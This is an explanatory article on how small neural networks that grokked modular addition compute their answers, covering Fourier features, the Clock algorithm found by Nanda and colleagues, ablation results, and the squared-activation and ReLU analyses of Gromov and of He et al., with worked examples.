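# How neural networks that grokked modular addition compute their answers

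## What is the task, and what does it mean to reverse-engineer a network?

Modular addition is addition on a circle of numbers instead of a line. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. The number at which the count starts again is the modulus, p. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, so the clock's 12 is written as 0. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37, since 150 − 113 = 37.

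Since 2022 researchers have trained small neural networks on such sums and then tried to work out how the networks reach their answers by studying the numbers inside them. The networks start from random numbers and learn only from examples, yet many of them end up representing the inputs as angles and adding the angles with trigonometry. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by the computations inside them, and modular addition is one of the field's most closely studied cases.

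### The table of sums

The whole task fits into a p-by-p table, with one cell for each ordered pair (a, b). For p = 113, the table has 12,769 cells. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained their main network on 30% of the cells, about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the rest.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol, not as digits, so at the start of training 7 is no closer to 8 than to 50. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this kind of experiment, compares the task to a Sudoku because some cells are filled in and the network has to fill in the rest from those alone. If a trained network has its numbers arranged in a circle, it learned that arrangement from the sums.

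Two very different solutions can fit the same training data perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with p = 5, where the training sums are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table can store those three answers but has no answer for 2 + 4, whereas addition mod 5 gives 1.

Some of the withheld cells are training cells with the inputs swapped, such as (8, 3) when (3, 8) is in the training set. Both pairs have the same sum, and a network that begins by adding the representations of its two inputs cannot distinguish them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, observed the effect of this in a network for p = 23 that they trained on 75% of the table. Once the network had memorized its training sums, it also got their mirror images right, but it failed completely on pairs that were new in both orders.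 For most of their experiments they train on the entire table, which makes training steadier but leaves no unseen cells on which to observe late generalization.

### The parts of the network

A one-hot input represents a number as a list of p entries, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. The embedding is a learned table that converts this list into another, which is 128 numbers long in the network of Nanda and colleagues. A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation.

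Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind today's language models. It reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign), and the researchers take the answer from its output at the equals sign. Attention carries information between positions by taking a weighted average of the symbols' representations. Their network has four attention heads, which each do this in parallel, followed by 512 ReLU neurons. Other researchers leave out attention and feed the embeddings of a and b directly to the neurons.

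The network outputs p logits, one score for each candidate answer, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so a network that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours solutions with small weights.

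### Grokking

Power and colleagues found that a network can memorize its training answers and, much later, learn to answer the withheld problems too. They called this grokking. In their best-known run, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It had nearly all its training answers right within 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing until step 100,000, and came close to perfect on the withheld cells only near step 1,000,000. Zhao measures grokking by the ratio of the time taken to generalize to the time taken to fit the training data, which is about a thousand here. Networks take longer to generalize when they have less training data. When the task was to compose rearrangements of five objects, and the network saw 25 to 30% of the table, removing each further percentage point added 40 to 50% to the median time. With plenty of data, training and withheld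 accuracy rise more or less together. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, the late improvement on withheld sums came after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

Weight decay clearly helps, but it is less clear that grokking requires it. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed for generalization compared with most other adjustments, yet their million-step run used none. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any pressure that favours simpler solutions). It may matter that Nanda and colleagues computed every step from the full training set, while Power and colleagues mostly used random batches and reported that noise in training improves generalization. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposed an answer to the open question of why the delay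 is so long. Researchers have also induced grokking on non-algorithmic data, as *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) recounts.

### Waves on p numbers

Most findings about these networks are statements about waves, and the tool behind them is the discrete Fourier transform. Take any list of p numbers, one for each input x from 0 to p − 1. It could be the weights that connect one neuron to each possible input. For odd p the transform rewrites the list exactly as a constant plus a sum of cosine waves:

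$$f(x) = c + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} r_k \cos(w_k x + \varphi_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The frequency k is the number of times the wave goes round the circle as x runs through the p inputs. The amplitude $r_k$ is the wave's strength, and the phase $\varphi_k$ is its horizontal shift. Frequencies above (p − 1)/2 add nothing, because a cosine of frequency p − k takes the same values at whole-number inputs as one of frequency k. For p = 113 that leaves 56 frequencies. Their amplitudes and phases, plus the constant, make 113 numbers, as many as the original list had, so the transform loses no information.

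To find how much of frequency k a list contains, one multiplies the list entry by entry with a cosine and with a sine of that frequency and adds up the products:

$$A_k = \frac{2}{p}\sum_x f(x)\cos(w_k x), \qquad B_k = \frac{2}{p}\sum_x f(x)\sin(w_k x), \qquad r_k = \sqrt{A_k^2 + B_k^2}.$$

The products add up to a large total when the list rises and falls in step with the wave, and otherwise they cancel. Comparing the two sums gives the phase.

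The table shows the wave of frequency 2 for p = 7. Increasing x by 1 increases the angle by 2 · 360/7, or about 102.9 degrees, and full turns of 360 degrees are subtracted. The last row shows the same wave with the input shifted by 3.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle in degrees | 0 | 102.9 | 205.7 | 308.6 | 51.4 | 154.3 | 257.1 |
| cos(w₂x) | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
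| cos(w₂(x + 3)) | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

The shifted row is still a wave of frequency 2 with the same amplitude, but its phase differs by three steps of the angle, or 308.6 degrees. Any shift s changes only the phase, because $\cos(w_k(x+s)) = \cos(w_k x + w_k s)$ and $w_k s$ does not depend on x. Most other building blocks lack this property. For example, shifting $x^2$ by s gives $x^2 + 2sx + s^2$, a mixture of three different powers.

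Adding b to a is a shift by b, which changes the phase of each wave but never mixes one frequency with another. The waves also account for the wrap-around. For example, 150 and 37 differ by 113, which turns the angle of every wave by a whole number of circles, so each wave has the same value at both numbers. Waves therefore suit modular addition in a way that they would not suit an arbitrary table.

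Any list of p numbers, even a random one, can be written as a sum of waves, so finding waves in a network's weights is no discovery in itself. A list that is 1 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else contains all the frequencies in equal strength, and a random list typically spreads over all of them too. Finding waves becomes evidence only when a few frequencies make up nearly all of the sum. The good fit between waves and the task also doesn't explain why a network would find them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training need not discover Fourier features just because they can represent modular addition.

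### What counts as reverse-engineering

The formula (a + b) mod p completely describes the behaviour of a network that has learned the task perfectly, but it doesn't explain how the network computes its answers, because a stored table of all 12,769 answers would behave identically. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one whose steps match the model's internal steps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires both an algorithm (the "what") and an account of which parts of the network carry it out (the "where"). For modular addition, reverse-engineering therefore means stating an algorithm precisely enough to write down its intermediate quantities, finding those quantities in the weights and activations, and then interfering with the network to check that its answers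 depend on them.

How well the quantities have been found is a matter of degree, usually measured by variance explained. One sums the squared differences between the measured values and the proposed formula, then divides by the total squared deviation of the values from their mean. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the variation that the formula reproduces. Suppose a neuron's seven weights are 1.1, −0.3, −0.8, 0.6, 0.5, −0.9 and −0.2. Their mean is 0 and their squares sum to 3.40. The squared differences from the unshifted wave in the table sum to about 0.04, so that wave alone explains about 99% of the variance.

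A formula that explains most of a neuron's variance may still miss part of what the neuron computes. Nanda and colleagues count the neurons for which a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance, so up to 15% can go unexplained. The unexplained variance may be noise left over from training or part of the network's computation, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

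Ablation can help settle it. The researcher removes a component, or replaces it with something uninformative, and measures how much worse the network performs. Nanda and colleagues tested the skip connection, a path that carries data past the 512 neurons unchanged, by setting it to zero (zero ablation) and to its average value (mean ablation). Accuracy did not change. The loss rose from 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 · 10⁻⁷ with zero ablation and 7.3 · 10⁻⁷ with mean ablation. Although the loss had tripled or quadrupled, it was still so small that they ignored the path in their analysis. Ablation therefore takes some judgement too, at least when the damage is slight. Zeroing the attention heads did much more damage, raising the loss to 24.3, which is far worse than guessing.

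The same operation works on waves. One transforms the logits, sets the amplitude of one frequency to zero, transforms back and measures the loss again. A careful test checks both that removing the parts identified as essential ruins the network's performance and that removing everything else leaves it intact. Zhao points out that an explanation that passes may not be the only one that would. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that a circuit (the part of a network that an explanation singles out) is usually expected to reproduce the behaviour, leave out nothing that matters and contain nothing superfluous, but that these requirements are in tension.

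Reverse-engineering a network is far easier when someone can list every possible input. No language model can be run on every sentence, so a claim about one of its neurons rests on a sample, and the neuron may behave differently on other text. For modular addition with p = 113, a researcher can record a neuron's activation on all 12,769 pairs, lay the values out as a 113-by-113 grid and transform the grid exactly. The training and test sums come from one table, so a failure on the test sums cannot come from a change in the kind of data. The correct rule is known in advance, and Power and colleagues note that a single graphics processor is enough to reproduce their experiments quickly. These conveniences let researchers check a proposed algorithm on every input the network can receive, though it is fair to object that they may make the task too easy to be informative.

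## What algorithm did the first transformer taken apart use?

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed turns each input number into a set of angles, adds the angles for the two numbers, and compares the sums with the angles for every candidate answer. They called this procedure Fourier multiplication, and it later became known as the Clock algorithm, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Adding the angles is like starting a clock hand at the angle for one number and turning it by the angle for the other.

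Lieberum noticed strongly periodic patterns in the trained network's weights and activations, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights, without having it in mind beforehand (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*). An explanation found this way will naturally fit what the researcher has already seen in the network, so it needs tests that it could fail.

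### Adding angles

First, the embedding converts a into the pair $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$ for each of a handful of frequencies k, and it does the same for b. The pair gives the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle $w_k a$. This step is easy because the embedding has a separate entry for each of the 113 inputs, and those entries can hold any values, including those of a wave.

Next the network needs the coordinates of the combined angle, $w_k(a+b)$. If x stands for the angle $w_k a$ and y for the angle $w_k b$, two standard identities supply them:

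$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

(The paper's version of the first identity has a typo that multiplies $\cos(w_k a)$ by itself.) Both identities multiply a function of a by a function of b. This is the hard step, because a network mostly adds things up with fixed weights, and no weighted sum of waves in a and waves in b contains such a product.

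The last step gives each candidate answer c a score:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given c, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, so the score is a weighted sum of two quantities the network has already computed. The output weights only have to contain those constants. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, and for a prime p that happens only when c is the right answer.

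Take 5 + 4 with p = 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434), or about −0.22, and the second gives about 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 degrees plus one full turn.

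The table shows the scores that each frequency gives to the seven candidates.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
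| All three | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores highest with 1, but its neighbours score 0.62. Each added frequency raises the right answer's score by 1, while the wrong answers' scores partly cancel because different wrong answers score high at different frequencies. With frequencies 1 and 2, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.40. With all three, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

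A single wave separates the right answer from the others much less clearly when p = 113. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 steps from the right answer is off by 8 · 14 = 112 steps of the circle, one short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998. Frequency 35 gives the same candidate −0.990, so its two scores add up to nearly 0, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network in the paper uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours about −1.97. The highest score for a wrong answer is 2.59, at 16 steps away. The trained network doesn't weight its waves equally, so its scores follow this pattern only roughly.

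### Waves in the weights and activations

If the network works this way, its embedding should contain only a few strong frequencies. Nanda and colleagues treated each of the embedding's 128 positions as a list of 113 values, one per input. They applied the Fourier transform to each list and combined the strengths at each frequency. Only six of the 56 frequencies had more than negligible strength. Nanda and Lieberum point out that a network that did not use waves would have had a roughly uniform spectrum. Five of the six are the key frequencies. The sixth, 31, plays no significant part later in the network, and they did not know why.

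Later parts of the network show the same periodic patterns. For example, the attention of one head varies with frequency 35, and the activation of the first neuron with frequency 42. Such quantities depend on both inputs, so the researchers used a two-dimensional transform, which splits a 113-by-113 grid into 12,769 components, nearly all of them products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Only 20 of these components were of significant size in the logits. They are the four products of sines and cosines used in the identities, at each of the five key frequencies. No product of waves with different frequencies, such as 14 in a and 35 in b, was of significant size.

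Nanda and colleagues call this periodicity suggestive, which seems right, because it shows which ingredients the network has but not how the network combines them.

### From neurons to scores

The weights between the 512 neurons and the 113 logits allow a more specific test. They form a table with one row per candidate answer and one column per neuron. (The table is the product of two weight matrices, which can be merged because the skip connection hardly matters.) If the network carries out the last step of the algorithm, each column should be a weighted sum of ten patterns, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ for the five key frequencies. A table of this size could need as many as 113 independent patterns. These ten reproduce it with a remainder less than 0.55% of the table's size, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

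Each of the ten patterns has its own list of 512 weights, one per neuron. If the algorithm is right, the sum of the neuron activations, each multiplied by its weight for $\cos(w_k c)$, must be proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$. The fit to the weights doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't use the activations. Apart from small terms, the sum for frequency 14 was 44.6 times the product of the two cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the two sines. These coefficients are close to the equal sizes and opposite signs that the first identity requires. A plus sign would have produced a wave in a − b, which is no use for addition. The single wave $44.1\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ explains 93.2% of the variance of the full sum, and the figures for all ten patterns range from 93.2% to 98.2%. Even the worst-matched coefficients, 60.5 and 65.5 at frequency 52, give a wave of strength 63 in a + b and one of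 only 2.5 in a − b.

They then fitted the logits themselves with the formula

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the only free choices are the five strengths $\alpha_k$. There are about 1.44 million logits, 113 for each of the 12,769 input pairs, and these five numbers account for 95% of their variance. Using the formula in place of the real logits lowered the test loss from 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 · 10⁻⁸.

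However, a formula for the logits does not show how the neurons produce them. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31, using two variants of the same training method. For both kinds of network, a fitted trigonometric function gave the right answer on every withheld pair, but one kind spread its computation over effectively 154 of the 256 neurons in its first layer and the other over 254.

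### Where the products come from

In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, some of the products come from attention. At the equals sign, each head pays almost no attention to the equals sign itself (0.1 to 0.4% on average), so it divides its attention between a and b. The share that goes to a is close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\,[\cos(w_k a + \varphi) - \cos(w_k b + \varphi)],$$

with one frequency for each head. This form explains 97.9 to 99.1% of the variance, depending on the head.

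To see how that yields a product, ignore the phase $\varphi$, write x and y for the angles of a and b again, and suppose that the head copies the value sin x from the first position and sin y from the second. The weighted average of the two values is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}[\sin x+\sin y] + \gamma\,[\cos x-\cos y]\,[\sin x-\sin y].$$

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives $-[\cos x\sin y+\sin x\cos y]$, which equals $-\sin(x+y)$, plus terms that depend on only one input. The head multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b because its attention shares and the values it carries are both waves.

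Two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining two have attention patterns of frequency 42 with opposite signs, and they carry almost the same values. Their products therefore cancel, and together they add up the waves of a and b at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads compensate by amplifying the waves.

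That leaves the neurons to form at least the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Nanda was surprised that ReLU could do this. Nanda and Lieberum give an approximation that explains it, with the same x and y:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos x + \cos y) \approx 0.71 + 0.695\cos x + 0.695\cos y + 0.43\cos x\cos y.$$

The product arises because ReLU makes the effect of one input depend on the other. When cos x is 1, raising cos y from −1 to 1 raises the exact output from 0.5 to 2.5. When cos x is −1, the same change raises it only from 0 to 0.5, because ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The approximation gives increases of 2.25 and 0.53, compared with the true 2 and 0.5.

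So each neuron should follow a formula with nine terms at a single frequency: a constant, the four waves in a or b alone, and their four products. Nanda and colleagues fitted such a formula to each of the 512 neurons, and for 433 of them (84.6%) it explained more than 85% of the variance. This result was not guaranteed, because a neuron can take input from all five frequencies, and cutting off part of a wave generally produces further frequencies. The neurons' output weights are also organized by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits only through $\cos(w_{14}c)$ and $\sin(w_{14}c)$. The network therefore contains five mostly separate adders and sums their scores.

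Individual neurons are messier than the algorithm. Nanda and Lieberum write the first neuron, which belongs to frequency 42, as the sum of a constant (109), sizeable waves in a alone and b alone, and products that include −10 cos x cos y and 38 sin x sin y. Those two products combine into −24 cos(x + y) + 14 cos(x − y), so this neuron's output depends partly on the difference of the inputs. The weighted sum over all neurons cancels nearly all of this, along with the waves in a or b alone, and leaves the waves in a + b. Nanda and Lieberum also found a group of neurons tied to no particular frequency. These neurons are positive for every input, so ReLU never changes them, and their purpose is unclear.

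### Ablations

All the evidence so far comes from measuring the network without changing it. But a wave can be present without affecting the answer, as frequency 31 seems to be, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network in several ways and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 · 10⁻⁷ |
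| Keep only the neurons' waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.5 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten neuron patterns that feed the key frequencies | 1.2 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing the ten patterns raised the loss above 4.7, the level of uniform guessing. Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. If the network still relied on memorized answers, this should have raised the loss, because one would expect those answers to be spread thinly over many frequencies. The researchers also tracked the loss under two ablations of this kind during training, calling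 these measures restricted loss and excluded loss.

The improvements are small in absolute terms. A loss of 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ already gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%, and a 70% reduction changes only the last of those digits. Part of the improvement also follows from the method when the researchers keep only waves in a + b or replace the logits with the fitted cosines. Both changes discard every component that distinguishes two pairs with the same sum, and a sum of cosines with positive strengths always peaks at the right answer. The tests could still have failed. If the key frequencies had contributed little to the real logits, the fitted strengths would have been small, and the loss would have risen towards 4.7. The most convincing evidence is probably in the last two rows of the table, which show that the same ten patterns are enough on their own and that the network is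 useless without them.

The trained weights are public, so others can repeat the measurements. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, ran the network again and found that it got all 12,769 answers right, with a mean loss of 2.4122 · 10⁻⁷. They also varied its inputs continuously, beyond the 113 numbers it was trained on, and found that it then no longer adds angles exactly.

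### Other seeds, depths and moduli

To check that their findings weren't specific to one network, Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each had three or four key frequencies, though not the same ones. Removing a network's key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered it from about 2 · 10⁻⁷ to about 6 · 10⁻⁸, much as in the main network.

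For their other variations, they report mainly how well the formulas fit. The table shows the range over the runs in each group. The middle column covers the sum of cosines fitted to the logits, and the right-hand column covers the waves in a + b that the neurons supply. Most rows for the varied set-ups give the average over a network's key frequencies, while the rows for the main network and the other seeds give the range over individual patterns.

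| Networks | Variance of logits explained | Variance of neuron sums explained |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | 95% | 93–98% |
| 4 other seeds | not listed | 93–99% |
| 6 runs with 40–90% of the table as training data | 64–99% | 83–99% |
| 5 runs with two layers | 84–92% | 72–95% |
| 5 runs with p = 53 | 89–98% | 90–98% |
| 5 runs with p = 109 | 95–99% | 95–98% |
| 3 runs with dropout of 0.2 | 71–74% | 65–71% |
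| 3 runs with dropout of 0.5 | 86–89% | 86–89% |

The networks for p = 109 behaved just like the main one. Those for p = 53 generalized only with five times the weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that with only 2,809 cells in the table, the weight penalty for memorizing is so small that weaker weight decay doesn't favour the general solution. The networks for p = 401 generalized straight away, but the paper lists no fits for them.

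In one run that trained on 80% of the table, the predicted cosines explained only 63.9% of the variance of the logits, the lowest figure among the networks with weight decay. This network had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41. It still got over 99.95% of the answers right, and the waves in a + b explained 94.1% of the variance of its neuron sums. Its neurons do seem to add angles, but the formula for its logits is clearly incomplete.

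These runs used dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout is a form of regularization that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, 20% or 50% of them here. The resulting embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies at all. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks had not trained for long enough, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it computes. The runs with dropout of 0.2 were also slightly less accurate, at around 99.6%.

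They conclude from these results that every network trained with weight decay that generalized uses "some variation" of the Clock algorithm. The evidence for the four extra seeds is nearly as strong as for the main network. It is weaker for the two-layer networks, because in one of those runs the waves in a + b explain only 72% of the variance of the neuron sums, so that network may also be doing something else. All the networks were small transformers with ordinary attention, trained on prime moduli.

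## How does a two-layer network without attention add?

In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, attention formed some of the products of waves and the ReLU neurons formed the rest. In a network without attention, the neurons must form all of these products. The simplest such network has two layers of weights, and each hidden neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b before applying its activation function. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave weights that make this network add correctly and found that training produces nearly the same weights.

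The neurons in Gromov's network square their input instead of applying ReLU. This makes the mathematics much easier, because the square of a sum includes the product of its terms: $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$.

### One neuron, nine waves

Each neuron has one frequency k. Its weight for the first input is $\cos(w_k a + \varphi_1)$, its weight for the second is $\cos(w_k b + \varphi_2)$, and its output weight for candidate c is $\cos(w_k c + \varphi_3)$. The phases $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ can take any values, but $\varphi_3$ must equal $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$.

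To see why, write w for $w_k$ and let $A = wa + \varphi_1$, $B = wb + \varphi_2$ and $C = wc + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$. The neuron adds $(\cos A + \cos B)^2\cos C$ to the logit of c. The square expands to

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B).$$

Multiplying two cosines gives half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. Applying this rule to each term times cos C gives nine waves:

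| Wave in | Strength | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 1/2 | none |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| c | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2a − c | 1/4 | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | −2φ₂ |
| a − b + c | 1/2 | 2φ₁ |

The first row is $\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is the score from the Clock algorithm at half strength. It has no phase because the output phase cancels the two input phases. The other eight waves have a combined strength of 3.5, seven times that of the first row, so a single neuron is nearly useless for adding.

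Many neurons together can add because the eight unwanted waves depend on the phases and the useful one does not. Suppose the neurons share a frequency, and $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are drawn independently and uniformly from the circle. Each unwanted wave then averages to zero across neurons, while the useful wave is the same in every neuron. In a sum over $N$ neurons, the useful part grows in proportion to $N$ and the unwanted part only like $\sqrt{N}$, so using four times as many neurons halves the unwanted part relative to the useful part.

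Carefully chosen phases can do better than random ones. With eight neurons per frequency, all eight unwanted waves cancel exactly if $\varphi_1$ increases by 45 degrees and $\varphi_2$ by 90 degrees from one neuron to the next. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also treats the solution as exact for squared activations.

Gromov's weights use every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2, unlike the transformer with its five. Adding up all the waves gives

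$$\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos(w_k z) = \begin{cases}(p-1)/2 & \text{if } z \text{ is a multiple of } p,\\ -1/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With z = a + b − c, this has one high value, at the right answer, and the same lower value at every other c. The three frequencies gave the same pattern for p = 7, with 3 at the right answer and −0.5 everywhere else.

Gromov then trained such networks with p = 97. They grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay or any other explicit regularization, though regularization made them generalize sooner. In the trained networks, $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3$ clustered tightly around zero, and even more tightly with AdamW, a common training method that includes weight decay. The trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the handwritten weights needed, presumably because training adjusts the phases so that they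 cancel better than random ones. Gromov claims "complete interpretability" for these networks. This claim is a little too strong, because their weights were still less purely periodic than the formula at the end of training, although more data and longer training narrowed the gap.

### What a ReLU network learned

He et al. trained a network closer to ordinary practice, with 512 ReLU neurons, on the whole addition table for p = 23. The network uses the same weights for both inputs, so the two input phases are equal. If that shared phase is $\varphi$, Gromov's rule predicts an output phase of $2\varphi$.

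They found that each neuron's input weights followed a single cosine almost perfectly, its output weights followed a cosine of the same frequency, and the output phase was twice the input phase. For networks with separate weights for the two inputs, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports one frequency per neuron and compares the output phase with the sum of the two input phases. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) disputes that a single ReLU neuron always ends up with one frequency.

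Together, the 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies, and their weights were of similar size, so no neuron dominated. Which frequency a neuron ends up with depends on its random starting weights. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. He and colleagues checked this by multiplying the phases by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and averaging the cosines and sines of the results. All the averages were close to zero. The multiples 2 and 4 matter most for squared activations. If $\varphi_1 = \varphi_2 = \varphi$ in the table of nine waves, six of the unwanted waves have a phase of $\pm2\varphi$ or $4\varphi$, so they cancel when those averages are zero.

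He et al. call this majority voting. Each neuron also raises the scores of some wrong answers because of its frequency and phase, but these errors differ between neurons and largely cancel in the sum, while the contributions to the right answer add up.

To test how much the variety matters, they built networks of 128 neurons with all the weights at the same scale and restricted either the frequencies or the phases. The loss averaged 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3.0 · 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7.4 · 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. The next table shows the results when they kept all the frequencies but confined the phases to part of the circle. The middle column, which follows from a short integral, gives the size of the remainder from averaging a wave of phase $2\varphi$ over that range.

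| Range of phases | Remainder at 2φ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 72° | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 144° | 0.23 | 2.0 · 10⁻³ |
| 216° | 0.16 | 1.2 · 10⁻⁹ |
| 288° | 0.19 | 3.5 · 10⁻⁷ |
| 360° | 0 | 7.4 · 10⁻¹⁵ |

With the narrowest range, the network did worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of about 3.1 for p = 23. Oddly, a range of 216 degrees worked better than one of 288 degrees. This is because the loss depends on how well the unwanted waves in the remainder cancel, and a wider range doesn't always cancel them better.

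### The false peaks at 2a and 2b

Sharing one phase between the inputs has a cost. Two of the unwanted waves, those in 2a − c and 2b − c, have phases $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2$ and $\varphi_2 - \varphi_1$. Both phases are now zero, so no spread of $\varphi$ can cancel these waves. For squared activations, the average contribution of a neuron with frequency k is therefore

$$\tfrac12\cos w_k(a+b-c) + \tfrac14\cos w_k(2a-c) + \tfrac14\cos w_k(2b-c).$$

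Suppose that each frequency has N neurons and that each neuron's contribution is multiplied by the same strength g. Adding up the frequencies turns each of the three waves into a spike, which gives the formula that He and colleagues prove:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \frac{gN}{2}\left(-1 + \frac p2\,[c = a+b] + \frac p4\,[c=2a] + \frac p4\,[c=2b]\right).$$

A square bracket equals 1 if the equality inside it holds mod p and 0 otherwise. A perfect indicator would peak at the right answer and have the same lower value at all the others. This "flawed indicator", as they call it, has two extra peaks, each half as high as the true one when measured from the value at the remaining answers.

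Take 5 + 4 with p = 7 again. The right answer is 2, and the false peaks are at 2 · 5 = 3 and 2 · 4 = 1. With g = 1, dividing the logits by N gives:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit divided by N | −0.5 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.375 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores highest because the two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, never fall on the same wrong answer. For odd p, 2a and 2b are equal mod p only when a = b, and then both also equal a + b, so they reinforce the right answer. The right answer leads by gNp/8 when a and b differ, and by four times as much when they are equal.

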